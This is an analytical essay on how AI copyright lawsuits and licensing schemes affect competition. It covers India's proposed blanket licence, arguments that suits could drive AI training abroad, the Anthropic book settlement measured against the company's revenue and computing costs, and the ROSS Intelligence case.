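Much of this disagreement depends on the form a licence would take. The News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) explains that a collective management organisation takes over the rights of many owners, sells licences to those rights and distributes the royalties. A small developer then needs one contract instead of hundreds, which reduces the costs that are the same for developers of any size.

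Membership is usually voluntary, so a collective licence covers only owners who have joined. Under extended collective licensing, which the Open Markets Institute recommends exploring, the licence also covers owners who have not joined, usually unless they opt out. A compulsory licence goes further and legally obliges owners to accept a set payment. Both schemes make it easier for new developers to get text, but they also make it harder for owners to refuse. ProMarket's *AI Content Licensing* summarises a proposal for a compulsory licence by Kristelia García, who argues that it would lower the barriers for new AI companies without harming content producers.

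How the fee is calculated matters at least as much, because a flat fee burdens a start-up far more than a share of its revenue does. Under a revenue share, a group that gives its model away and earns nothing pays nothing.

A revenue share with a minimum payment would bring the fixed cost back. It is also hard to say how much of a large company's revenue comes from AI when the AI improves an existing search engine or office program.

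India's government has proposed a scheme that combines these features. On 8 December 2025 its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade released a working paper proposing that developers be allowed to train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access in return for royalties, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. Owners could not opt out. Developers would pay a single collecting body a fixed share of their worldwide gross revenue, but only after commercialising the model, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). The committee that wrote the paper worried that separate negotiations would burden start-ups, as Mondaq's *Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training* notes.

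The plan also includes retrospective royalties, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*. These could reduce the advantage of companies that trained their models before anyone had to pay, which a licence covering only future training would not do.

The scheme is still a proposal. India's technology ministry backed it in December 2025, but in May 2026 *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (Scaria, 2026) was still describing the first part of a working paper. The scheme's effect on newcomers would depend heavily on the rate, since a start-up that could afford to pay 1% of its revenue might not survive paying 10%.

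The proposal has Indian critics too. In its *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026), the Takshashila Institution accepts the aim of helping start-ups compete on equal terms but thinks the plan would stall innovation. It doubts that one official body can find the right price without a market. It also doubts that the money would reach creators, citing a labour welfare fund that held ₹52 billion it had collected but not paid out. It prefers a copyright exception for data mining that owners can opt out of, with commercial licences for private datasets.

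### Testing the designs against a model

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models creators who decide how much effort to put into their work and an AI company that buys it, to find which arrangement would encourage people to keep producing good training material. In the model, free copying fails because creators earn too little. Strong individual rights also fail, even if negotiating costs nothing, because a dominant buyer pays too little.

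A simplified example shows how an AI company that sets the price for a writer's work can reduce how much the writer produces. Suppose each unit of quality in the work is worth $10 to the company. The first unit costs the writer $1 to produce, the second $2, and each further unit $1 more than the last. At $10 a unit, the writer would produce ten units and the company would keep nothing. At $5 a unit, the writer stops at five and makes $10 after costs, while the company keeps $25, the most it can get by setting a price per unit. The other five units are not produced, even though each is worth at least what it would cost to make.

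Dai and colleagues find that this underpayment is worst for the most original creators, because the AI company prefers representative data. In a second version that runs over time, people rely more on a good AI model, their work becomes more alike, and later models trained on that work get worse.

These results suggest that court victories alone would not check the largest developers. If the plaintiffs won everything, each author could refuse to sell, but the buyer would still have most of the power over the price. More buyers would weaken that power, so creators would benefit if new developers survived.

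The paper's remedy is an intermediary that negotiates for all the creators and pays each according to what their work contributes. In the simple example, the intermediary could offer all ten units for $70. The company would keep $30 instead of $25, and the writer would make $15 instead of $10. This supports collective licensing and weakens Takshashila's complaint about market prices, since a market with one powerful buyer also produces the wrong price.

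It gives less support to India's version. A payment that depends only on the developer's revenue does not reward better or more original work unless the collecting body distributes it that way, which would require knowing what each work contributed. Dai and colleagues assume the body knows this, and they describe their scheme as a benchmark, not a finished policy. Sag thinks nobody can reliably trace those contributions, while Radsch says some licensing start-ups have built tools that do. That technical dispute probably matters more to creators than the choice between a court and a legislature.

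The model has only one AI company as a buyer, so it does not test whether the intermediary would let new companies enter. The company pays a lump sum, which causes no trouble with one buyer, but a start-up that had to pay the same lump sum as Google would face a new barrier to entry. Scaling the payment to revenue would fix that, but it would also take a share of every extra dollar a developer earned, giving all developers, including start-ups, slightly less reason to grow.

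## The argument that suits drive development abroad

Some critics expect copyright suits to push AI development out of the United States. OpenAI warned the US Patent and Trademark Office that copyright barriers could "drive innovation to a foreign jurisdiction with relaxed copyright constraints", according to the lawyer Mattias Rättzén's *Location Is All You Need* (2024). OpenAI had a reason to say this even if it did not plan to move, because a government that fears losing an industry may soften its rules. In *Is AI’s Copyright World Flat, or Will AI Flatten the Copyright World?* (2024), IPWatchdog asks whether "offshoring" is a practical option or only a lobbying argument.

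### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that suits drive AI abroad may mean any of three things. A company might move its training, renting or building servers in another country and doing its copying there while its engineers and headquarters stay in California. A company might move entirely, with its staff, management and legal domicile going abroad. Or companies might stay where they are while developers already based abroad gain an advantage because they avoid a cost that American companies pay.

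Each claim needs different evidence. A survey showing that no American developer had left would count against any claim that companies are moving, but it would not show whether foreign rivals were catching up. The consequences also differ. If a company moves only its training abroad, American regulators can still act against it and injured users can still sue it. If the whole company leaves, regulators and users lose much of that power. If foreign rivals gain, American law still covers the American developers, but they make up a smaller part of the industry.

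### The Justice Department's version

In its statement in the OpenAI litigation, the US Department of Justice makes only the claim about foreign rivals and does not suggest that an American company would move its training or headquarters. The department's concern is national security, because AI can help analyse intelligence and improve weapons, and foreign adversaries want it for the same purposes. It argues that rules making it much harder to build an AI industry in the United States therefore favour adversaries who are "not so encumbered". The department does not name these adversaries or describe the rules they work under. Its argument is not specific to copyright, so it would apply equally to injury suits or a safety law if those were costly enough.

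The department's footnote on licensing predicts that American companies will be at a disadvantage to rivals in countries that "do not consistently respect U.S. intellectual property law". But foreign rivals can also gain this advantage lawfully. A Japanese developer that relies on Japan's copyright exception avoids the licensing fee, and US copyright law generally does not govern copies made in Japan.

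A foreign developer that pays nothing for text still needs chips, engineers and customers, so a modest licence bill might slow the leading American developers without letting anyone overtake them. An article in Lawfare goes further than the department, which claims only a competitive disadvantage. The article calls copyright suits an "existential threat" to leading American labs and describes their lead over China as fragile.

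### Choosing where to train

Rättzén explains how a company could move its training abroad and keep selling to the same customers. Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs copying within its own borders. Countries disagree about whether a developer may copy protected works for training, so the same training run can be lawful in one country and infringing in another. A developer can copy works and train a model in a lenient country, then sell the model in a strict one. The strict country's law doesn't apply to the copying, which happened elsewhere, and it generally doesn't stop the sale of a model whose answers don't reproduce the copied works. Rättzén calls this the "transnational data loophole".

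How well the loophole protects a developer depends on which parts of its work stay at home. Suppose the developer moves only its servers abroad, and engineers in California still give the instructions. In Rättzén's view, the copying happens where the server is, so a person who orders it from another country at most contributes to someone else's act. If that act was lawful where it happened, there is no infringement to contribute to.

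US courts have disagreed about how far US copyright law reaches abroad. In *Subafilms* (1994), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, held that authorising the distribution of copies abroad did not infringe US copyright. In *Update Art* (1988), the Second Circuit had allowed US law to reach foreign copying made possible by an infringement in the United States. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, a developer that downloaded pirated books in New York and then trained on them in Singapore might gain very little from moving the training. It would have to download the books abroad too.

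Rättzén thinks copyright owners are unlikely to establish infringement anywhere if a developer moves its servers, staff and business abroad. Moving the whole company therefore gives more legal certainty than moving only the training, but it costs far more.

IPWatchdog is more sceptical. It says that if a company in Singapore downloaded a British publisher's material from servers in the UK and trained a commercial model on it without a licence, the company and its British users could be liable in the UK. Rättzén's analysis points to the opposite conclusion, because the company stores its copies in Singapore, and he supports it with more case law. A British court might have settled part of this when Stability AI argued that it had trained its image generator outside the UK, but Getty Images withdrew its claim about the training, as A&O Shearman's *Training and deploying AI models around the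 world* notes.

According to Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, Google avoided liability in Europe by scanning the books for its book search in the United States, where it could plead fair use. Europeans could still use the service. The difference between legal systems drew the copying into the United States, which had long been the more lenient country. Developers would have a reason to leave only if the suits changed that.

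### Whether countries are converging

The more similar countries' copyright laws are, the less a developer gains by moving. Sag and Yu (2025), in *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training*, surveyed the United States, the EU, the UK, Japan, China, Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, among others, and argue that the laws are becoming more similar. They describe an "emerging international equilibrium" in which countries use different legal forms but are moving towards allowing some training without the copyright owner's permission.

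Sag and Yu give three reasons for this. Copyright protects an author's expression but not ideas or facts, so it is easier to permit a use that extracts patterns from a text without showing the text to anyone. Governments want an AI industry. And countries that rewrite their copyright law tend to choose a position between the extremes, which Sag and Yu call a "race to the middle".

Lancieri and colleagues doubt that countries will broadly harmonise their AI rules. They think governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and will accept worse models in exchange for control. They expect fragmented rules, with occasional cooperation between friendly countries, and see a risk that companies will play governments off against each other until the rules become very weak.

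The two accounts are partly about different things. Sag and Yu describe copyright exceptions, while Lancieri and colleagues predict the future of AI regulation in general, including privacy and control over chips. Countries could easily agree on copyright exceptions while fighting over other AI rules.

Even if countries agree that copyright law should allow some AI training, developers may still have a reason to move. In *Global Copyright Risks for AI Training* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025), the legal scholar Anupam Chander found that the EU, the United States, Japan and China all accept some exception for training but differ on its conditions, and that there is "surprisingly high risk" in the United States. A developer would move to a country whose conditions suit it. One that depends on pirated books gains nothing from a country that allows training only on lawfully obtained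 copies, while one whose best sources have refused permission needs a country that lets it ignore the refusal.

Other evidence against convergence has less bearing on whether developers would leave the United States. Most countries have passed no new legislation on copyright and AI training, according to Rosati's *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training* (2025). *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations for Global AI Leadership* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, lists the UK, Australia and India as considering more restrictive or uncertain approaches. A developer leaving to avoid American suits would not move to any of those three countries.

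But a developer needs only one good destination. If twenty countries adopted compromise rules and one rich country with plenty of computing power stayed far more lenient, developers would still have an incentive to move there. International law may limit how lenient that country could be. Under the "three-step test", members of the World Trade Organization must confine copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its owner. Wolters Kluwer's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* calls the test a ceiling on every national legislature, though it acknowledges that some commentators think the test does not prevent AI training.

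The bigger problem with relying on Sag and Yu is that they list American litigation among the things that could upset the equilibrium. The United States is near the middle only as long as fair use covers a good deal of training. If the New York Times and its fellow plaintiffs win before Judge Stein and again on appeal, the country will become one of the stricter places to train, and its rules will diverge from those abroad just when developers have large bills to avoid. Convergence is therefore a good reason not to worry about relocation if the suits mostly fail, but a poor one for people who hope the suits will succeed and cost the developers a great deal.

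### When a move would pay

Moving abroad makes sense for a developer if it saves more in legal costs than it spends on the move, the new country has the chips, power and staff it needs, and it can still sell the product where its customers are.

Moving abroad saves a developer legal costs only on future training. A developer that moves next year still owes whatever a court awards for copies it made in the United States last year. Anthropic could not have escaped its $1.5 billion settlement by opening a data centre overseas after the copying. A newcomer that has not yet copied anything could avoid much more of its potential bill, but it would have less money to move.

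Rättzén says servers and people can move almost anywhere "with little difficulty". That is plausible for storing a library of books but much less so for training a frontier model. He writes in the same article that developers typically build a model only once because it takes so much time and so many resources. Lancieri and colleagues point out that most of the necessary chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, and that the United States and the EU have worked to keep the most advanced ones out of China. The country whose copyright law is most favorable to developers may therefore not have enough chips.

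On the other hand, a developer would need the foreign servers only for training, and could then bring the weights home and run the model from American data centres. Copyright owners might reply that the weights contain copies of their works, as the Presley owners allege against Anthropic, in which case bringing the weights home could itself infringe.

In most cases, whether a developer gains by moving training abroad depends on whether it can keep its home customers. Suppose it expects $1.5 billion in legal costs if it trains at home and $100 million if it trains abroad, and that moving costs $400 million. It saves $1 billion by moving. Now suppose its home country adopts a market access rule, which applies the country's copyright standards to every model sold there, wherever it was trained. If the developer moves and complies so that it can keep selling at home, it pays the full $1.5 billion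 plus $400 million for the move. If it moves and gives up its home customers, it gains only if they would have brought in less than $1 billion in profit.

The EU has adopted a rule of this kind for general-purpose models in its AI Act, but lawyers disagree about its legal effect. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) reads the rule, together with the EU's code of practice, as preventing OpenAI from selling its services in the EU if it trained on a pirate website hosted in Ukraine. Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether EU copyright law covers training that takes place elsewhere. Rättzén notes that on a narrow reading, the Act only requires a developer to have a copyright policy. Moving training abroad would achieve little if several large markets enforced strict versions of the rule. Rättzén expects that developers would then either train one model to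 the most demanding standard or abandon some markets.

The United States has no such rule for copyright. Rättzén thinks it may be one of the countries least likely to adopt one, because its courts presume that a federal law applies only within the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise. A developer that trained abroad to avoid American copyright suits could therefore probably still sell the model to Americans, which makes the relocation argument stronger on this point than its critics acknowledge.

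Congress could close that route. An appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, and in 2018 Congress responded by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data wherever they keep it. Lancieri and colleagues think companies relatively rarely move an activity abroad to avoid a rule, partly because companies expect governments to respond like this, but they give no figures.

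Training abroad offers much less protection against suits over what a model produces, because those suits concern what reaches the customer. Disney's case against Midjourney would be much the same if Midjourney had trained its model in Singapore, and so would a suit by the family of someone who died after talking to a chatbot. The developer could avoid such suits only by giving up its American users, which would usually cost more than defending the suits.

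An American court could award damages against a foreign developer that never had offices or money in the United States, but the plaintiff might be unable to collect. Courts abroad can refuse to enforce an American judgment, as an American court refused to enforce a French order that Yahoo take down listings for Nazi memorabilia. Injury suits may therefore give foreign rivals some advantage over American developers, even though the suits give American developers little reason to leave.

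## How large legal bills are beside the other costs of building AI

Predictions that lawsuits will concentrate the market or push developers abroad assume that legal costs are large enough, relative to developers' other expenses, to make some quit or move. *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the suit over pirated books, provides the best measure so far because Anthropic has paid most of the settlement and published its accounts.

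### How Anthropic won on training and still had to pay

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024, accusing it of training its models on hundreds of thousands of copyrighted books, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores* (2026). In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, but he treated how Anthropic got and kept the books as a separate matter.

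Anthropic bought some print books, scanned them and destroyed the paper copies. Alsup thought this was fair use too, because the company had paid for each book and only changed its format. According to AI Central's *Just Take the Cash*, the company also downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library that it didn't need for any training run. Sher Tremonte notes that Anthropic kept pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them. Alsup found that these copies replaced purchases the company could have made, and ordered a trial over them.

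He then certified a class action, which allowed the three authors to sue on behalf of other owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025) put the class at up to 7 million books and the possible damages at up to $1 trillion. Seven million awards at the $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement would total $1.05 trillion.

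The final list of books was far shorter, at about 482,000 works, because it included only books that had an identifier such as an ISBN and whose owners had registered the copyright in time. The maximum damages for those works were $72.3 billion, about 40% of the $183 billion at which investors had just valued Anthropic. The company told the court that it felt "inordinate pressure" to settle, and it did so in September 2025, three months before the trial was due to start.

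### What the settlement covered

The settlement created a fund of $1.5 billion plus interest, or about $3,000 a book. Anthropic gets no money back if owners don't claim their share. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín had taken over the case. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) states that she heard arguments on 14 May 2026 and considered submissions from 54 class members. She rejected objections that the sum was too low and gave final approval on 20 July.

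By April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works, according to National Law Review, and 350 opt-outs had removed only 1,802 of them. The authors' lawyers asked for $187.5 million and received about $101.6 million, or 6.8% of the fund. Their fee came out of the fund, so it did not raise Anthropic's bill. Anthropic paid its own lawyers on top of the $1.5 billion.

About $1.38 billion remained after deducting $2.6 million in expenses, an $18.2 million reserve for running the settlement, and the fee. That is roughly $3,130 for each claimed work, close to the $3,100 a book that Graeber expects in NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*. Authors have to split the money with their publishers. The first payments arrived in November 2026.

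In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of the listed books. They can still sue over its models' output, anything it did on or after 25 August 2025, and books not on the list. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and the copies it made from them, but it keeps its models. Tod Cohen, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Law, considered that a win for the company. Anthropic also told the court that it had not used the pirated datasets to train any commercially released model, which would probably have made an order to destroy those models hard to justify.

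The $1.5 billion therefore settles one group of claims, and Anthropic faces several others. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* lists suits by owners who opted out of the settlement, music publishers and Reddit, plus four actions in Canada. Anthropic has not published an estimate of their total cost. The music publishers expect their second suit to be one of the largest US copyright cases outside class actions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*.

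### From four months of revenue to eight days

Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic reaches $1.5 Billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* that Anthropic had just raised $13 billion when it settled and expected at least $5 billion in revenue over the next twelve months. The $1.5 billion settlement equaled 30% of that $5 billion, 11.5% of the new funding and 0.8% of the company's valuation.

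Anthropic's valuation helps explain why it settled. If losing at trial would have destroyed the company, paying 0.8% of its value to settle made sense for shareholders once they put the chance of losing above 0.8%. A company worth $100 million would never pay $1.5 billion to settle the same claim, because its shareholders could not lose more than $100 million.

Anthropic's revenue then grew very quickly. The company disclosed the figures in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, and in a later amendment. The totals in the table come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and, for the third quarter of 2026, from CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

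| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Time needed to take in $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 37 years |
| 2024 | $386 million | 3.9 years |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 4 months |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | 17 days |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 8 days |

Comparing the settlement with revenue understates the burden on a company that loses money. The settlement made up nearly a fifth of Anthropic's $8.06 billion operating loss in 2025, so investors in effect paid for it. Investors kept funding the company, which raised another $65 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and about $93.5 billion from its listing, according to Infobae.

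Anthropic could also pay in instalments. It paid $300 million in 2025 and most of the rest in the summer of 2026. The last $450 million is due in September 2027, or 30 days after a qualifying funding event if that comes sooner, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much in less than three days.

A copyright bill can shrink like this relative to revenue because the facts that set its size are fixed long before trial, as AI Central points out, while revenue can keep growing. If a defendant's revenue grows 40-fold during the case, the bill becomes small by comparison. A rival that copied the same books but whose revenue stayed at Anthropic's 2024 level would still owe almost four years of revenue. Injury claims probably would not shrink in this way, because they tend to grow with the number of users.

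Nolan quoted James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, who said the payment was "not so big as to threaten Anthropic's viability or competitive position". Events since then support him. Luke McDonagh of the London School of Economics told her that $3,000 a work was manageable for the large AI companies but might be less so for smaller ones. Neither gave figures for a smaller company, but Anthropic's costs in 2023, when it was smaller, give some idea. Its revenue and operating loss that year imply total costs of about $590 million, and the settlement was two and a half times that.

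### Legal bills and computing bills

Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which relies on a draft that The Wall Street Journal saw. The settlement was about a fifth of that. In the third quarter of 2026 the company spent $9.9 billion on computing, so the settlement equalled about two weeks of that spending (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*).

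These totals cover answering customers' requests as well as training, so a single training run costs much less. If one run took a tenth of the quarter's spending, it would cost just under $1 billion, less than the settlement. On that assumption, the settlement cost Anthropic about as much as one or two big training runs, which is a significant loss but not one that would force a company to stop competing.

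The gap is wider for data centres. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is roughly 600 times the settlement. According to Asianet Newsable, the smallest of the large contracts described in the draft prospectus was $31 billion for Microsoft's services, still 20 times the settlement.

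Licences also look small next to OpenAI's costs. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, against revenue of $13.07 billion, and close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. These figures come from a leaked statement, not a public filing. OpenAI's News Corp deal reportedly costs about $50 million a year, or 0.15% of that spending, so 68 such deals would equal a tenth of it.

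Larger legal bills are possible. Nolan reported that lawyers expected Anthropic's price to serve as an anchor in other settlements. The publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft assert 10.8 million works, which at $3,000 each would cost $32.4 billion, nearly as much as OpenAI spent in 2025. A news article would presumably settle for much less than a book, and the defendants dispute that they owe anything. But even the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 a work would come to $8.1 billion. What companies have paid in legal bills so far is small beside their computing bills, but what they might have to pay could be about as large.

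### Whether computing costs already keep the same companies out

Legal costs make no difference to a newcomer that cannot afford the computers. Suppose a developer goes ahead with a project only if it is worth more than its computing cost C plus its legal cost L. The legal cost then changes the decision only for projects worth between C and C + L, because the developer would drop any project worth less than C even without legal costs and would go ahead with any project worth more than C + L.

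If a frontier developer has a $1.5 billion legal bill on top of $20 billion in other costs, the legal bill stops only projects worth between $20 billion and $21.5 billion. If a small company spends $5 million on computing to train a specialised model and owes the statutory minimum, $361.5 million in total, for the same 482,000 pirated books, the legal bill stops every project worth between $5 million and $366.5 million. That range probably includes most projects a small company would attempt.

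At the frontier, computing costs already exclude nearly everyone whom a bill like Anthropic's would exclude. Smaller developers can afford to rent the little computing power that a small model needs, but their damages don't shrink with the size of the model. A start-up that had raised $100 million in total could settle for about 33,000 books at Anthropic's price per book before its money ran out, and Anthropic's whole bill would be 15 times its funding.

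Buying the books would avoid most of this bill. Deven Desai, a professor at Georgia Tech, gave Bloomberg Law a price of about $20 a book. At that price, the band narrows to projects worth between $5 million and $14.6 million.

The law firm Sher Tremonte is more pessimistic. It thinks that large developers may be able to absorb licence fees or risk long litigation, but that neither option may be viable for the next generation of start-ups. Its only evidence of cost is the News Corp deal, and a start-up building a legal or medical tool would not need News Corp's archive.

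Money for legal bills may be harder to raise than money for computing, at least for a company that investors are not already competing to fund. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in financing, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*, and Anthropic is a major customer of Amazon's cloud and chips. A supplier that lends for computing gets some of the money back as sales, but a loan to pay a judgment brings the lender no such sales.

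Neither cheaper lawsuits nor cheap capital would remove the computing barrier. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, yet customer demand exceeds the computing power available to it, according to its prospectus. Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it wants, Asianet Newsable reports. A newcomer with less money and no history as a customer would presumably find it even harder to get enough computing power.

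### How concentrated the market is now

The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published an opinion in July 2026 on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. According to AI Central, the authority found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the market for AI agents. AI Central does not say whether the share is based on users, revenue or something else.

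Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the companies' percentage shares. Even if the three leaders split their combined 84% equally, which gives the lowest possible total, the squares of their shares add up to 2,352. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies treated any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The authority also expects the leaders' influence over other businesses to grow. Less than 5% of online shops' traffic currently comes from agents, and the authority predicts 20 to 25% by 2030. A shop loses data about its customers when they complete a purchase inside an agent, and the agent's developer decides which sites appear in an answer. Developers would keep this influence even if courts made them pay for every book they copied.

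The leading company can change even in a concentrated market. Anthropic had less than $400 million in revenue in 2024, and in May 2026 investors valued it at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time. It rose while bearing the largest copyright class settlement on record. One company's rise during an unusual boom does not show that paying helped, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bill of this size decides which company leads.

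The concentration is also hard to attribute to the settlement. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had paid only $300 million of the fund, and the French opinion appeared the following month. Fear of lawsuits could have discouraged newcomers well before then, but a count of existing companies would not include those that never started.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used an automated search of more than 13,000 public documents to map supply, funding and partnership links among about 9,700 organisations. The records are dated and cover lawsuits as well as deals, so a researcher could look for changes in a company's suppliers or investors after a lawsuit. However, the search started from 36 large model developers, and the researchers warn that coverage is densest around such companies. The data is therefore most likely to miss small developers, whom legal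 costs threaten most.

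## What happened to small companies that were sued

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence, a legal search start-up, in 2020. ROSS closed within a year, long before a judge decided whether it had infringed copyright. The major record labels sued the music generators Suno and Udio in 2024. Both were still operating a year later, partly because they made deals with some of the labels.

### ROSS Intelligence before the suit

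ROSS began in 2014 as a University of Toronto student project in a competition to find uses for IBM's Watson computer, according to the legal technology blog LawNext. It raised $4.3 million in 2015 and another $8.7 million two years later. A lawyer typed in a question, and the program searched about 10 million court opinions for relevant passages. National Law Review reports that ROSS charged about as much as Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, and meant to compete directly with it.

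Anyone may copy court opinions, but ROSS also needed legal questions matched with answers to train its program. Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of each point of law in an opinion, were close to that. According to the main ruling in the case, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025), ROSS asked for a licence and Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor.

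ROSS then bought about 25,000 memos from LegalEase, a company whose lawyers wrote legal questions and attached opinions that answered them well or badly. LegalEase gave its lawyers a guide to writing questions from Westlaw headnotes and told them not to paste the headnotes in, but many of the questions still followed them closely. According to National Law Review, a law firm that had invested in ROSS also lent its Westlaw subscription, which Westlaw's terms prohibited.

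### Seven months from suit to closure

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS on 6 May 2020, according to National Magazine's *The battle for legal information*. Thomson Reuters accused ROSS of copying to rush out a competing product without doing the work itself. Within a day, ROSS's founders replied that the suit was hurting their chances of raising money or merging with another company.

ROSS Intelligence announced on 11 December 2020 that it was closing. In its *Announcement* (2020), the company wrote that the suit had left it "unable to raise another round of funding" and that it was running out of money. It added that it had insurance for its litigation costs, so it would keep fighting in court after its service shut down on 31 January 2021.

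If that is right, legal exposure closed ROSS, which ran out of money even though its insurer was covering its lawyers' fees.

This account comes from the founders, who had reasons to blame Westlaw. ROSS had last raised money in 2017 and was looking for more during the first year of the covid-19 pandemic, so it might have struggled to raise money even without the suit. Testimony from an investor who turned ROSS down because of the suit would be stronger evidence. But the account is plausible, because investors can have good reason to refuse a company with an unresolved claim against it.

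Suppose a start-up needs $5 million to build a business worth $8 million, and a plaintiff has an even chance of winning an award of more than $8 million. Even if new investors owned the whole company, they could expect only $4 million back, so they would refuse, although the business would be worth more than it cost to build. Economists call the same problem "debt overhang" when the claim on the company is an old loan. In general, investors will fund a business that costs I to build and would be worth V only if (1 − p) × V is greater than I, where p is the chance that the plaintiff takes everything.

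Investors also lose little by waiting for a ruling, but a start-up with a few months of cash cannot wait. At a hearing in November 2020, the first judge on the case, Leonard Stark, asked Thomson Reuters' lawyer why he shouldn't conclude that the company was "just completely speculating" that ROSS had used its material. The question was a good sign for ROSS, but it didn't decide the case, and the founders announced the closure a month later.

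### How much ROSS might have owed

Thomson Reuters eventually accused ROSS of infringing 21,787 headnotes, along with Westlaw's system for sorting them and its editing of 500 opinions. Stephanos Bibas, who took over from Stark, compared 2,830 of the headnotes one by one with LegalEase's questions and the original opinions. On 11 February 2025 he ruled that ROSS had infringed 2,243 of them and left a jury to decide whether any of those copyrights had expired. The table applies statutory damages to both counts.

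| Award per headnote | 2,243 headnotes | 21,787 headnotes |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $1.7 million | $16.3 million |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $67.3 million | $654 million |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $336 million | $3.3 billion |

ROSS raised $13 million in its two reported funding rounds. It might have survived a $1.7 million bill, but every other figure in the table is more than the two rounds raised.

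The range is even wider because the law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work. Bibas held that each headnote is a copyrightable work and that Westlaw's headnotes together form a compilation, and he let Thomson Reuters choose which theory to take to trial. If a court awarded damages for a single compilation, ROSS could owe at most $150,000 for infringement. An investor in 2020 would have had to guess both who would win and how a court would count the works.

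Investors could hardly have predicted the result, since Bibas himself changed his mind about the case. In 2023 he left most of the issues, including fair use, to a jury. While preparing for a trial in August 2024, he studied the material again, postponed the trial and then ruled for Thomson Reuters on fair use without a trial.

### The appeal, and a cheaper lawful route

The Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling on 29 September 2026. Bibas had found that two of the four fair use factors favoured ROSS and two favoured Thomson Reuters, but the appeals court gave ROSS only one. Bibas had given ROSS the third factor because it showed its users no headnotes. The appeals judges gave that factor to Thomson Reuters because ROSS had copied whole headnotes when it could have worked from the free opinions.

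ROSS asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the panel had "asked the wrong question" at every step (Schliep, 2026, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December (Moreno, 2026, *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*). The case now goes back to Delaware for a trial on the remaining issues and damages, almost six years after ROSS stopped serving customers.

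The resulting rule would not be very expensive for a new legal search company to follow. Bibas wrote that ROSS could have made its own equivalent of the headnotes, or hired LegalEase to make it, without infringing. ROSS was already paying LegalEase's lawyers to write 25,000 memos. Having them work from the court opinions instead of the headnotes would presumably have taken longer, but ROSS could probably have afforded it.

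The suit hurt ROSS mainly because the company needed to raise money before the law was clear. A start-up that had copied nothing could have had the same trouble if the accusation was credible enough to worry investors. Clearer law would therefore help small companies even if it were fairly strict, at least where they can replace the protected material at a reasonable price. This is unusually easy in legal search because courts publish the raw material for free, but a company that wants to train on recent novels has no such substitute.

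### When the plaintiff is a competitor

People who think lawsuits check the largest developers argue that plaintiffs rarely bother with defendants who can't pay, but an established company can gain from a rival's closure even if it never collects any damages. A novelist who sues for money gains little by bankrupting the defendant, so being unable to pay protects a small company much better against the novelist than against a competitor. Thomson Reuters continued its lawsuit for years after ROSS had closed, though its reasons may have been ordinary, since it also wanted to protect its headnotes from other companies.

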